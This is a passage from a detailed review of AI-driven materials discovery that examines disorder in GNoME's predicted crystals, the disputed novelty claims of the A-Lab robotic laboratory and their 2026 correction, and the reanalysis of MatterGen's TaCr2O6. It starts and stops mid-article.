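This estimate is hard to reconcile with *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, whose model rated 63% of the same structures synthesizable. If at least 80% are disordered, then at least 43% of the list must be both disordered and rated synthesizable. For those entries, either one of the models is wrong or "synthesizable" applies to the composition and not to the ordered structure.

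### Did selection make disorder more common?

The share of compounds predicted to be disordered is about twice as high in GNoME's list as in the Materials Project. If the shares had been similar, disorder would still have been a flaw in the proxy, but there would have been no sign that selection had made it worse. The gap shows that the search as a whole raised the share of disordered compositions, but it doesn't show that the stability screen was responsible.

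Jakob and colleagues suggest two other causes. GNoME's list has more compounds of four or more elements, which are more often disordered. In the ICSD, ordered compounds most often have three elements, while disordered ones most often have four. GNoME also excluded compositions already in the Materials Project or OQMD, and this may also have contributed because both databases store ordered structures. A known disordered compound is often missing from both, so an ordered version of it could pass the filter. The rule may therefore have favored compositions that are actually disordered. That would be a Goodhart effect on novelty, because absence from these databases is a poor sign of novelty when disorder explains the absence.

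The stability screen probably added to the effect. A crystal is more likely to stay close to the hull, and so pass the screen, when a metal is replaced by a very similar one, and similar metals are also more likely to mix. DeepMind could measure this effect by running the classifier on the candidates that GNoME rejected and comparing the results with those for accepted candidates that have the same number of elements. This would take very little computation, because the classifier needs only formulas.

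"Selecting harder" can mean searching more combinations of elements with the same cut-off, which should bring in more disordered compositions. It can also mean requiring crystals to be lower in energy than their competitors by a wide margin. That should remove many of these compositions, because an ordered mixture of near-identical metals gains very little energy over the separate compounds. If disorder became less common as that margin grew, the proxy would be working as it should, and the fault would lie with the wide search and the generous cut-off. Researchers could check this by sorting the released crystals by margin.

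Merchant and colleagues report that their four-element crystals show a pattern of energy margins similar to that in the Materials Project, and they conclude that the search was not just "filling in the convex hull". If most of these crystals were ordered versions of nearly ideal mixtures, the margins should cluster near zero, unless the databases lacked the simpler compounds that compete with them. So the most extreme version of the objection is probably wrong. But an ordered crystal with a margin of 20 meV per atom could still become disordered in a furnace, because mixing can lower the free energy by 30 meV per atom.

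Disorder therefore fits extremal Goodhart only in part. It is common among ordinary compounds, and a chemist who had examined a few dozen random candidates would probably have noticed it, so the problem is largely enrichment, in which a known kind of flawed candidate takes up more of the list. But the proxy's error for each candidate also grows as more elements share a site, and the survey by Sun and colleagues excluded disordered crystals, so it couldn't show how well hull distance works for them. This part of the problem resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Omitting the entropy of mixing matters little for a typical ordered compound of three elements, but it can determine the outcome for a compound of five or six.

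### Does a disordered version count as a success?

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author on the GNoME paper who has since left DeepMind to found Periodic Labs, accepts that many entries will probably be disordered. But he told Nature that the tool's main purpose is to point to promising compounds that need further investigation. On this view, a chemist who investigates a prediction and finds a disordered crystal has still found a compound with the predicted composition. Gerbrand Ceder of Berkeley Lab, who co-led the work at the robotic laboratory, told Nature that making a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound "is typically characterized as a success".

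This defence has some force. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, treat new compositions and new structures as separate kinds of novelty. They note that changing the composition of a known structure step by step can make the search for new materials less risky and help chemists fine-tune properties. Jakob and colleagues add that the ordered structure can still give a rough estimate of a disordered material's properties.

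Confirming a predicted composition is stronger evidence for the prediction if the composition could easily have failed to form. When metals mix freely, almost any proportions will form a crystal, so making one particular mixture of terbium, holmium and thulium provides little support for the calculation that proposed it. Leeman and colleagues also argue that if a predicted material differs from a known one only in the order of its atoms, a claim of novelty requires proof of that order, because the disordered version would be the known material or a slight variation on it.

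Changing the label from "stable materials" to "candidate compositions, each with an ordered model structure" would remove the overclaim, but it would not make the structures safe to use for calculating properties. Ordered TbSmSeO₂ has no centre of inversion, but the disordered version would have one. Piezoelectricity, the production of a voltage under pressure, is impossible in a crystal with a centre of inversion, so a search of the list for piezoelectric materials could wrongly select this compound. Such mistakes could be common, because an unusually large share of the structures in GNoME's list lack a centre of inversion. Jakob and colleagues mention a similar case outside GNoME, in which a computational screen identified LiMoN₂ as a promising superconductor but the researchers later found that positional disorder removed the benefit.

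Disorder can also improve a material. Some lithium battery cathodes work well because lithium and other metals share sites. A search limited to ordered crystals can miss these materials.

### Adding disorder to the screen

Physicists have had methods for modeling disordered crystals for decades, but these are difficult to use on hundreds of thousands of candidates. Peng and Zhong rate the main options as follows.

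| Method | Treatment of shared sites | Fidelity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged atoms | An artificial average replaces the real atoms | Very low | High |
| Quasi-random cells | One or a few larger cells imitate random mixing | Medium | High |
| Cluster expansion | A fitted formula gives the energy of many arrangements | High | Medium |
| Ensemble averages | Many explicit arrangements, averaged by statistical weight | High | Low |
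| Monte Carlo and molecular dynamics | Extensive sampling, usually with atoms free to relax | Very high | Very low |

Even the quasi-random cells, which Peng and Zhong rate as efficient, need much more computing than a screen that uses cells of a few atoms. The computing needed for a standard DFT calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a cell with eight times as many atoms needs around 500 times as much.

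Learned models of energies and forces let researchers calculate each arrangement with far less computation. *Expanding the search space of high entropy oxides and predicting synthesizability* (2025) used one such model, MACE, on thousands of candidate oxides in which several metals share the same sites. It scored each candidate on the energy of mixing, the irregularity of the local bonds and a measure of entropy based on the spread of energies. The results agreed with DFT and earlier experiments, but the study covered only metals with a charge of +4 and left predictions of new materials to future work.

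Such models need to be very accurate, because Peng and Zhong warn that differences of a few meV per atom between arrangements can change which ones dominate. They report that early general-purpose models, including CHGNet, underestimated the temperature at which calcium and magnesium oxides mix. A version of CHGNet tuned to one family of manganese-rich battery materials had an average error of 2 meV per atom, but researchers screening the whole periodic table can't retune the model for every family.

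Other groups predict the disorder directly. *Dis-GEN* (2025) introduces a generative model, trained on the ICSD, that can propose crystals with several elements on one site. In *dis-GNN*, Dong, Prakash and Hennig describe a network that identifies disordered crystals and predicts how much of each element occupies a site. Both models represent disorder, but neither by itself establishes that the disordered crystal is stable.

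The classifier from Jakob and colleagues needs the least computation of these tools, and Margraf says in a University of Bayreuth news release that it can detect disordered materials even in large-scale workflows. The plan is to rely on the ordinary calculation for compositions that are probably ordered and use the more computationally demanding methods on the rest. For GNoME's list this would save little computation, because even the stricter cut-off would send about 443,000 of the 554,054 structures to the more demanding stage. The classifier would help more before any DFT calculation, when researchers could still skip compositions that are likely to be disordered, or combine interchangeable metals into a single candidate.

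## The A-Lab and its claim of new compounds

GNoME's list came with no laboratory success rate. On the day it appeared, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) in Berkeley published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, on the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that plans recipes, heats powders and identifies the products with little human help. They reported that it had attempted 58 compounds predicted to be stable by calculation and made 41 of them in 17 days. They described the 41 as novel and put the success rate at 71%. Unlike the count of GNoME's matches with experiments, this rate includes the failures.

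### How the team chose 58 targets

The team began with entries that the Materials Project marked as "theoretical", meaning they had no match in the ICSD, and kept those on the hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it. They dropped compounds that had only one or two elements, contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, or would need their elements to have unusual charges. These rules excluded many of the kinds of entries that Cheetham and Seshadri criticised in GNoME's list.

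To check novelty, the team removed any composition that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a dataset that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. This left 432 candidates. The team then calculated how these would react with oxygen, carbon dioxide and water at furnace temperatures, and kept the 146 that should survive in air. It picked 58 of these for which starting powders were readily available. Fifty were on the computed hull and eight were just above it. The team also cross-checked the hull against DeepMind's data, but the targets came from the Materials Project, so the A-Lab did not directly test GNoME's list.

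None of these filters accounted for disorder, so an ordered version of a known disordered compound could still count as "theoretical". An automated search by composition can easily miss the known compound, because chemists often report a mixed crystal as one member of a series, with fractions or a variable in the formula. For example, the target Ba₂ZrSnO₆ has the same composition as BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, which was already in the ICSD.

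### Recipes and second attempts

For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five sets of precursors. The first set used the most common precursor for each element, and the others were adapted from recipes for similar compounds. For MgNi(PO₃)₄, the model found a recipe for BaMg₂(PO₄)₂ and replaced its barium carbonate with nickel oxide. Another model estimated the furnace temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays for eight minutes.

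If no recipe produced a sample that was more than half target by weight, a different algorithm chose new recipes. It modelled solids as reacting two at a time and avoided intermediate compounds that would release little energy in forming the target. Early recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ stalled at two simple phosphates, which would have released only 8 meV per atom. The algorithm found a route through CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, which would release 77 meV per atom, and the resulting sample was 75% target. This method improved the yield for nine targets, including six whose yield had been zero.

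### Software that reads diffraction patterns

A powdered crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that can be used to identify it. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which elements occupy which sites. A mixture shows the peaks of all its phases at once, so it can be difficult to work out which phases it contains.

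The A-Lab used a neural network to suggest which phases were present. The team trained a separate version for each target, using simulated diffraction patterns of the target and of known ICSD phases with the same elements. The target's pattern was a prediction too, because the software had no measured one. DFT tends to slightly overestimate the size of crystal cells, which shifts the peaks, so the team corrected the size with another learned model.

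A second program then checked the network's answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. The usual measure of the mismatch is

$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}} - y_i^{\text{calc}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}})^2}}$$

where $y_i^{\text{obs}}$ and $y_i^{\text{calc}}$ are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle and $w_i$ is a weight. The corrected supplement by Szymanski and colleagues explains that they trained this program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lowering $R_{wp}$ in few steps. The training data were eight patterns from samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and the test data were three mixtures of two simple compounds. The A-Lab then applied the program to products with up to six elements.

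$R_{wp}$ is a proxy for having the right structure. Leeman and colleagues point out that a missing peak can raise it as little as slightly wrong peak shapes do, even though it may rule out the whole structure. They cite Brian Toby, who co-developed the refinement software that the A-Lab used and who advises that the best way to judge a fit is to look at the measured and calculated patterns and check that the model makes chemical sense.

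### Four types of error

Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, who had both criticised GNoME's list in the press, led the detailed response to the A-Lab. It first appeared in January 2024 as the preprint *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024), less than six weeks after the A-Lab paper, and a journal published it that March. It covers 43 products, the original 41 and two more that the Berkeley team made by reheating failed samples by hand. Seven of the 43 made up less than half of their samples. For the other 36, Leeman and colleagues counted four types of error:

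| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the metals are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound itself was already on record | 3 |

Many products have more than one error. Sixteen lack evidence of order but do not have a very poor fit, ten have a very poor fit but do not lack evidence of order, and eight have both problems. Better curve fitting alone would therefore have left at least 16 of the claims in doubt.

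Five of the products are oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal. Chemists described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. The compounds are related to the pigment Naples yellow, variants of which the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, a success rate of 5%. They concluded that it had discovered no new materials, because other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

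The critique by Leeman and colleagues has limits. They had to reconstruct the diffraction data from published figures, refitted only some of the patterns, and describe their fits as open to improvement. The lack of evidence for order in 24 products also does not prove that those products are disordered. X-rays barely distinguish indium from antimony, for example, and so could have missed an ordered arrangement. Leeman and colleagues argue that the known phase is the better explanation when it fits the data equally well, and that anyone claiming a new material has to rule it out.

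### Mg₃NiO₄ from prediction to powder

The Materials Project predicts that Mg₃NiO₄ has the same basic structure as table salt, with oxygen in place of chlorine and the metals in place of sodium. Nickel sits at the corners of each cubic cell and magnesium at the centres of its faces. This regular arrangement should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21°, which would be absent if the two metals were mixed at random.

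The robots heated magnesium oxide and nickel oxide to 1,000 °C but did not obtain the target. Researchers then reground the powder, heated it for another four hours and reported a pure phase. But the measured diffraction pattern has no peak near 21°, and in the structure file published with the paper, magnesium and nickel share sites at random.

The size of the crystal cell reveals the composition. When two similar oxides mix, the length of the cell's edge changes almost linearly with their proportions, a rule known as Vegard's law. The edge is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the product, so nickel's share of the metal atoms is

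$$x_{\text{Ni}} = \frac{4.214 - 4.203}{4.214 - 4.172} \approx 0.26$$

The formula requires 0.25, so the A-Lab's product has the intended composition. Leeman and colleagues conclude that it belongs to a series of disordered magnesium–nickel oxides that chemists have studied for many years. Szymanski and colleagues' corrected supplement lists a 1992 report by Feng and Seehra that covers this composition.

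The energies suggest why the ordered crystal did not form. At 1,000 °C, the formula for ideal mixing favors the disordered crystal by up to 31 meV per atom. The ordered compound was only 11 meV per atom more stable than the phases it had to form from. The 11 meV figure doesn't directly compare order with disorder, but together the two figures make disorder in the furnace unsurprising. Leeman and colleagues think another synthesis route might still produce the ordered form.

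The missing peak makes it fairly clear that the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ was not ordered. For MgTi₂NiO₆, the ordered and disordered versions have peaks at the same angles, with only slightly different heights. The known disordered compound, with 2% nickel oxide as an impurity, fits the A-Lab's pattern adequately, so the pattern is not evidence that the ordered version exists.

### Ceder's reply

Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, rejected the criticism. He told Nature that a detailed reanalysis had shown that the identifications were reliable and that "A-Lab made the compounds that it claimed it made". He also defended counting disordered versions as successes, calling this the standard for comparing theory with experiment.

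For Mg₃NiO₄, the two sides seem to agree about what the A-Lab made but disagree about whether it was the target. Ceder's standard is reasonable if the question is whether a composition will form a single crystal phase, since the calculation could not have predicted the disorder. But magnesium and nickel oxides mix in any proportion, as similar rare earths do, so the product is weak evidence for the calculation, and it is not new. A similar dispute later arose over a compound that MatterGen proposed.

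Leeman and colleagues also argue that order matters. In spinels, a common family of oxides, the degree of disorder determines magnetic behaviour and conductivity. Ceder's group also conceded that the A-Lab's work fell short of human standards, but said that it could rapidly prove that a substance can be made. Leeman and colleagues reply that the data for at least 40 of the 43 products could equally support the opposite conclusion.

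### The 2026 correction

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, amended the paper more than two years after it appeared. The correction says that the claims of novelty "were subject to misinterpretation" and that the materials were meant to be new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The article is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and its main figures have changed:

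| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Last words of the title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by the A-Lab | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The team removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ because it had mistakenly been in the training data, so it was not new even to the platform. Szymanski and colleagues reanalysed the diffraction patterns for the remaining 40 reported successes by hand and confirmed the A-Lab's conclusion for 36. For the other four, they could not tell from X-ray diffraction alone whether the target was present. Reviewers assessed this reanalysis after publication. The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same set as the 36 in the critique's table, which included Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two compounds that needed reheating by hand.

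The explanation that "novel" meant new to the platform fits only part of the original text. The 2023 paper said that the targets were absent from the training data, but the same sentence added that 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports, to the best of the team's knowledge. That is a claim about the scientific literature, not just the platform. The corrected article omits this claim, though the copy on PubMed Central still has a summary saying that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

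The corrected article also states in its main text that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success. The original gave a similar rule only in its methods section, for disordered versions that kept the target's composition and crystal structure.

Szymanski and colleagues now report that, for each of the 36, they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. This test is better than the original because they also tried to explain the pattern without the target. It shows that the target is present in ordered or partly disordered form, but not that the sample is pure, and the article says that many samples contain prominent by-products. In the sample meant to be Ba₂ZrSnO₆, for example, Leeman and colleagues found 21% BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ by weight, alongside another known compound and unreacted starting material. This synthesis failed if the target has to be ordered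 or make up most of the sample, but it could count as a success if some of the disordered version is enough.

### Three separate faults

Calling the compounds "novel" was an overstatement. The error didn't depend on how the compounds were selected, and specialists knew the limits of database searches. Accurate wording was enough to fix it, and the correction did so by withdrawing the claim that the compounds were new to science.

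The automated reading of diffraction patterns was a second fallible proxy, separate from computed stability, and better wording can't correct its misidentifications. Selection could also have made such errors more common, because the A-Lab kept trying recipes until the software reported success. It tested about six recipes per target. If the software wrongly reported success for 5% of failed samples, a rate chosen only for illustration, six independent failures would produce at least one false success about 26% of the time. The published data could be used to check for this effect, since the reanalysis should then have confirmed a smaller share of the successes that came after many attempts than of those from the first recipe.

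The correction resolves most of the doubt about identification, since a manual check confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. That rate doesn't suggest that the successes were mostly products of the software's errors. But the check used the team's own definition of success and the same diffraction data, and Leeman and colleagues consider measurements of composition just as important. The two sides therefore still disagree about how many targets the A-Lab made.

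The remaining fault concerns the choice of targets. Combining computed stability with absence from the ICSD selected many materials that chemists already knew in disordered form. The corrected supplement gives the best evidence of how common this was, because Szymanski and colleagues list the earlier literature they found for each target. Counting their entries gives this result:

| Earlier report of the same or a related material | Targets | Made or possibly made | Not made |
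|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 44 | 38 | 6 |
| None found | 13 | 4 | 9 |

"Made or possibly made" includes the four inconclusive compounds and the two that needed reheating by hand. Counted this way, the team obtained 86% of the targets with a related compound on record but only 31% of those without one. Leeman and colleagues dispute the evidence for all four successes in the second group. The overall success rate therefore mostly reflects how well the A-Lab could remake known materials or make close relatives of them.

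Thirteen targets are too few to give a precise rate, and some of the earlier reports describe related rather than identical compounds. The team may also have searched harder for reports of compounds it believed it had made. The nine failures do not show that those targets are impossible to make. The team attributes six of them to slow reactions, which longer heating might overcome.

It is unclear whether computed stability became a worse guide as selection became stricter. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear correlation between a target's computed stability and whether the A-Lab made it. But little can be learned from this, because every target had passed nearly the same cut-off and none was far above the hull.

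The team attributed 11 of the original 17 failures to slow reactions and three to errors in the calculations. One of the three was La₅Mn₅O₁₆, which was computed to be stable because DFT placed a well-known competitor, LaMnO₃, 120 meV per atom above the hull. Regressional Goodhart would predict such errors, but they account for only three of the 50 targets computed to be stable. For synthesis, then, computed stability looks more like a filter with known limits than a failed proxy.

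Selection may have done more harm to novelty. Most targets were oxides and phosphates of common elements with easily obtained precursors. Chemists have explored these combinations thoroughly, so a compound that forms easily has probably been reported already. If that compound is disordered, the team's checks could miss it. As with GNoME, confirming this would require checking the rejected candidates, in this case against the literature.

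The gap was known beforehand, since Bartel, a co-author of the A-Lab paper, had warned in a 2022 review that disorder can reshape the hull. Accurate wording would correct the announcement, but a laboratory looking for new compounds would still waste furnace time on known ones. The correction doesn't solve this problem because it changes how the team describes and scores the products, not how it chooses targets. Running the classifier from Jakob and colleagues before choosing targets would have helped, because it flagged most of the A-Lab compounds with known disordered forms.

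## MatterGen and the compound TaCr2O6

Microsoft published MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures, in January 2025, a year after the first detailed criticism of the A-Lab. Its developers knew of that criticism and built a novelty check that allows for disorder. They also had a laboratory make one of the compounds the model had proposed. Even so, a chemist later identified the product as a slight variation on an oxide known since the early 1970s.

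### Generating crystals instead of filtering them

MatterGen is a diffusion model, the type of AI model behind many image generators. It proposes crystals directly, whereas GNoME produced candidates in bulk and discarded nearly all of them. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) report training MatterGen on 607,683 crystals from the Materials Project and Alexandria, another large database of calculations.

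During training, a program corrupts each crystal step by step. It shifts the atoms, distorts the cell and replaces the elements with blanks until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To generate a crystal, the network starts from noise and applies these reverse steps, without calculating any energies. Any bias towards stable crystals comes from the training examples, which were all on the hull or fairly close to it.

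The developers can also steer the model towards a property. They add small modules to the network and train it further on crystals labelled with that property. During generation, the program compares the network's predictions with and without the desired label and exaggerates the difference. For bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides, about 5,000 labelled crystals were enough, though only two had a modulus above 400 gigapascals (GPa). With a limit of 180 DFT property calculations, steering found 106 stable and new structures above that value, while screening existing databases found 40. Zeni and colleagues caution that some structures on both lists could be the same alloy in different proportions.

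### How many of the crystals were stable and new

The MatterGen team counted a crystal as stable if its DFT energy was less than 100 meV per atom above the hull. This standard is much looser than GNoME's, which required a crystal to be on the hull. The main result is the SUN rate, the share of generated crystals that are stable, unique and novel by computed criteria. The supplement to *A generative model for inorganic materials design* also gives the SUN rate for a cut-off of zero.

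| Share of 1,024 generated crystals | Less than 100 meV/atom above the hull | On or below the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Stable against the Materials Project | 78% | 13% |
| Stable against a larger set of 850,384 crystals | 75% | 3% |
| Stable against the larger set, unique and novel | 39% | 1.7% |

Adding more competing phases removed three quarters of the crystals that had seemed to be on the hull, but hardly changed the share that passed the looser cut-off. The looser cut-off is therefore less sensitive to missing phases, but passing it is weaker evidence of stability.

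In the published *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that the choice of cut-off would strongly affect the claim that MatterGen was twice as good as earlier generators. The team replied that only 8% of its training crystals were on the hull, so a model that imitates them should rarely produce crystals on the hull. The team set the cut-off at 100 meV because the amorphous limit is between 50 and 900 meV per atom, depending on the chemistry. A strict cut-off can also exclude useful materials. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) used MatterGen with a target near 100 meV because the form of hafnium oxide wanted for devices is typically about 50 meV per atom less stable than the ordinary form.

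Some of the compounds that met the stricter cut-off are still implausible. Seventeen of the 1,024 crystals were new and on the hull, including KCl₈ and AlI₇. With their usual charges, potassium can bind one chloride ion and aluminium three iodide ions, so both formulas contain far more halogen than expected, like TbSmF₃₀ in GNoME's list. In another of the seventeen, TbCe(Ho₂Te₃)₂, three rare earths that would probably mix occupy separate sites. The team trained MatterGen on DFT results and also judged it by them, so similar oddities are unsurprising. Finding out whether they become more common near the hull would require counting them among the crystals that passed only the looser cut-off.

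Experimental records provide better evidence that MatterGen can propose real materials. The team kept 6,126 ICSD crystals out of the training data. Among ten million generated structures, it found matches for 69% of the crystals held back at random and 23% of those missing from the Materials Project in July 2022. The second group is the harder test, because crystals held back at random are more likely to have close relatives in the training data. Like GNoME's matches, neither percentage is a success rate for the proposed structures.

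### A novelty check that allows for disorder

In the first round of review, MatterGen's developers counted a structure as novel if it was absent from their reference database. A referee called this definition "certainly not enough", citing the critique of the A-Lab by Leeman and colleagues. In response, the developers added 117,652 disordered ICSD crystals to the database and wrote a new matching program.

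The program treats two elements as interchangeable if their electronegativities differ by no more than 1 and their atomic radii by less than 30%. These limits cover 95% of the pairs that share sites in the disordered ICSD crystals. The program then lets interchangeable elements share sites and checks whether two structures become the same. Two ordered structures with the same formula but different arrangements of similar metals can therefore count as one material.

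The program compares a generated crystal with a disordered one only if the proportion of each element agrees to within 10%, and two ordered crystals only if their formulas are identical. In the supplement, the team acknowledged that whether different proportions of interchangeable elements make different materials is an "open question", and chose to count them as different. The team tested the program on 24,256 ordered versions of 1,196 disordered alloys, and every answer was correct. But each ordered version was built from its own parent alloy, so the test provides little evidence of how the program handles relatives with clearly different proportions.

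The new check changed the results much more for some tasks than for others. The first row below gives percentages of generated crystals, and the other rows give numbers of structures.

| Task | SUN result with the standard check | SUN result allowing for disorder | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target property | 44% | 39% | 11% |
| Bulk modulus above 400 GPa | 114 | 106 | 7% |
| Strong magnets with low supply risk | 107 | 49 | 54% |
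| Strong magnets | 248 | 59 | 76% |

When the team reviewed ten of the magnet candidates by hand, eight were ordered versions of well-known iron–cobalt alloys. Steering towards strong magnetism led the model to a family in which the same disordered material can appear under many ordered structures. This is the enrichment described earlier, with novelty as the goal. Steering towards a high bulk modulus did not affect the count in this way, so the problem depends on which materials perform best on the target property.

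### From 32,768 candidates to one powder

For the laboratory test, Zeni and colleagues generated 8,192 crystal structures for each of four target bulk moduli (50, 100, 150 and 200 GPa), then applied a series of filters.

| Filter | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| None | 32,768 |
| Contains oxygen, which usually makes synthesis easier | 7,919 |
| Within 50 meV/atom of the hull according to a learned model | 2,196 |
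| Neither a duplicate nor a match to the reference data | 551 |
| Stable vibrations according to the learned model | 119 |
| Within 30 meV/atom of the hull according to DFT | 75 |
| Chosen by experts | 4 |

MatterGen replaced the first stage of a conventional search, but the filters remained. The experts preferred compounds with few elements, available starting materials and plausible surroundings for each atom.

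Three of the four attempts failed. The attempt to make Mn₃NiO₆ produced a known compound, Mn₂NiO₄. LaMoO₄ showed no diffraction peaks, and a referee pointed out that it would probably need lanthanum with an unusual charge. Cr₂MoO₆ showed no peaks either, and chemists had already made it at high pressure in the 1970s. The novelty check had missed it because the ICSD has no entry for it.

The fourth target was TaCr₂O₆, generated for a modulus of 200 GPa. DFT placed it 24 meV per atom above the hull and predicted a modulus of 222 GPa. Researchers at the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology milled chromium with tantalum oxide, heated the powder in air, then held pressed pellets at 1,500 °C for 36 hours. The product had the rutile structure, found in a common form of titanium dioxide, but tantalum and chromium shared the metal sites at random. This disorder is unsurprising because, by the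 formula for ideal mixing, mixing the metals in a ratio of one to two at 1,500 °C lowers the free energy by up to 32 meV per atom, which is more than the ordered crystal's distance from the hull.

The team measured stiffness by pressing a diamond tip into a pellet at four places. This gives Young's modulus $Y$, the resistance to stretching, which they converted to the bulk modulus $K$:

$$K = \frac{Y}{3(1 - 2\nu)}$$

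Here $\nu$ is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched, and the team took its value, 0.30, from DFT. The four results were 141, 154, 167 and 169 GPa. The team used the highest as its best estimate because pores in the pellet would make the material seem softer. That is reasonable, but the claim of a result within 20% of the target depends on it, since the highest value is 16% below 200 GPa and the average, 158, is 21% below. The conversion is also sensitive to the calculated ratio. A ratio of 0.25 would turn 169 GPa into 135, and 0.33 would turn it into 198.

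Microsoft's announcement, *MatterGen*, described the product as "a novel material" whose structure matched the proposal, "with the caveat of compositional disorder".

### Juelsholt's reanalysis

In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026), Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist at the Humboldt University of Berlin, disputed both the novelty and the composition of the product. Juelsholt compared it with Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂, a disordered rutile that chemists first reported in 1971 and whose structure they solved in 1972. In the same notation, TaCr₂O₆ is Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂. The published drawings look different, but the arrangements match when one crystal is rotated by 90°. The edges of the two cells differ by less than 1%, and the oxygen positions agree within the measurement error.

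The known compound was in the reference data for MatterGen's novelty check. The check probably did not report a match because of its 10% limit on proportions, since the known compound has 50% more tantalum per oxygen atom. Juelsholt's title places the compound in the training data, which is only partly right. The training data did not include the disordered ICSD entry, but it did include at least three ordered versions of the same composition, listed as TaCrO₄. MatterGen was therefore trained on this family of oxides and generated a compound with a different ratio of the two metals.

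Juelsholt's other objection is to the diffraction analysis. A structure model normally includes displacement parameters, which describe how far the atoms move around their average positions. This motion weakens the diffraction peaks, especially at high angles. In the team's published structure, all these parameters were zero, which would mean the atoms do not move.

The mistake matters because the same peaks are used to estimate how much tantalum is present. A tantalum atom has 73 electrons and a chromium atom 24, so tantalum scatters X-rays much more strongly. A model that leaves out atomic motion can still fit the peaks if it includes too little tantalum. An incorrect tantalum content may also have caused the error in atomic motion. Zeni and colleagues built their disordered model with the predicted proportions of 33% tantalum and 67% chromium. If they kept these proportions fixed and the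 sample contained more tantalum, the fitting program could have made up for the missing scattering by reducing the motion to zero.

When Juelsholt refitted the data with realistic atomic motion, he got a main phase of Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ and 10% Cr₂O₃ by weight as an impurity, compared with the 2% the team had reported. His fit is closer to the measured pattern, with a mismatch score of 1.5 compared with the team's 3.6. But to get realistic motion he had to correct for the instrument, and he had to guess which correction to use. When he fixed the motion at a much lower value, the tantalum share was still 41%, although the fit was much worse. He accepts that his composition may be wrong too and recommends measuring the sample again.

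The recipe allows a rough check of the composition. The starting powders contained two chromium atoms per tantalum atom, so any chromium left over as Cr₂O₃ must be missing from the main phase. If no chromium evaporated, 10% Cr₂O₃ would leave tantalum on about 40% of that phase's metal sites, and 2% would leave it on just over 34%. Each side's oxide figure is roughly consistent with its own tantalum figure, so measuring the leftover oxide more accurately would help to decide between them.

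Juelsholt also doubts that the compound's bulk modulus makes it interesting. The known Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂ has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa, compared with the 169 GPa measured for MatterGen's compound, and he argues that an accurate model should have proposed the stiffer one. This is his weakest argument, because the 12 GPa gap is smaller than the spread between the team's four measurements, and the known compound would have been useless to a team looking for something new. If MatterGen did generate it, the novelty filter should have removed it. Juelsholt also calls the compounds superhard, but Zeni and colleagues point out that a superhard material needs a high shear modulus as well as a high bulk modulus.

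He concedes that, apart from a group of iron-based oxides, he could not identify any other published MatterGen prediction as a known compound. Zeni and colleagues had already said that those oxides were probably ordered versions of disordered ones. His analysis is therefore strong evidence about one compound, but it does not show that most of MatterGen's predictions are already known.

### The case for the MatterGen team

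Juelsholt did not contact the team before publishing, but the team's replies to referees and its supplement answer part of his criticism. The team disclosed the disorder from the start and told the referees that the compound was novel under a definition it had written down. Juelsholt agrees that nobody had reported the exact composition Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂. The team also published its diffraction data and fitting files, which allowed him to find the zeros.

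The team also gathered separate evidence about the composition after a referee objected that TaCr₂O₆ would require tantalum with an unstable charge of +6 if chromium had its usual charge of +3. It examined the sample by X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which reveals the charges of atoms near the surface, and found tantalum at +5 and chromium at both +3 and +4. The team concluded that this supported its formula.

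That evidence helps the team against the simplest version of the criticism, that the product is identical to the known compound, Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂. All the chromium in that compound can have a charge of +3, so any chromium at +4 suggests that the sample contains a higher proportion of chromium than the known compound. But for the charges to balance, half the chromium would be at +4 in the team's composition and about a quarter in Juelsholt's. Distinguishing between these compositions would therefore take a reliable measurement of the ratio of +3 to +4 chromium, in the bulk of the sample as well as near the surface.

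### When a new ratio counts as a discovery

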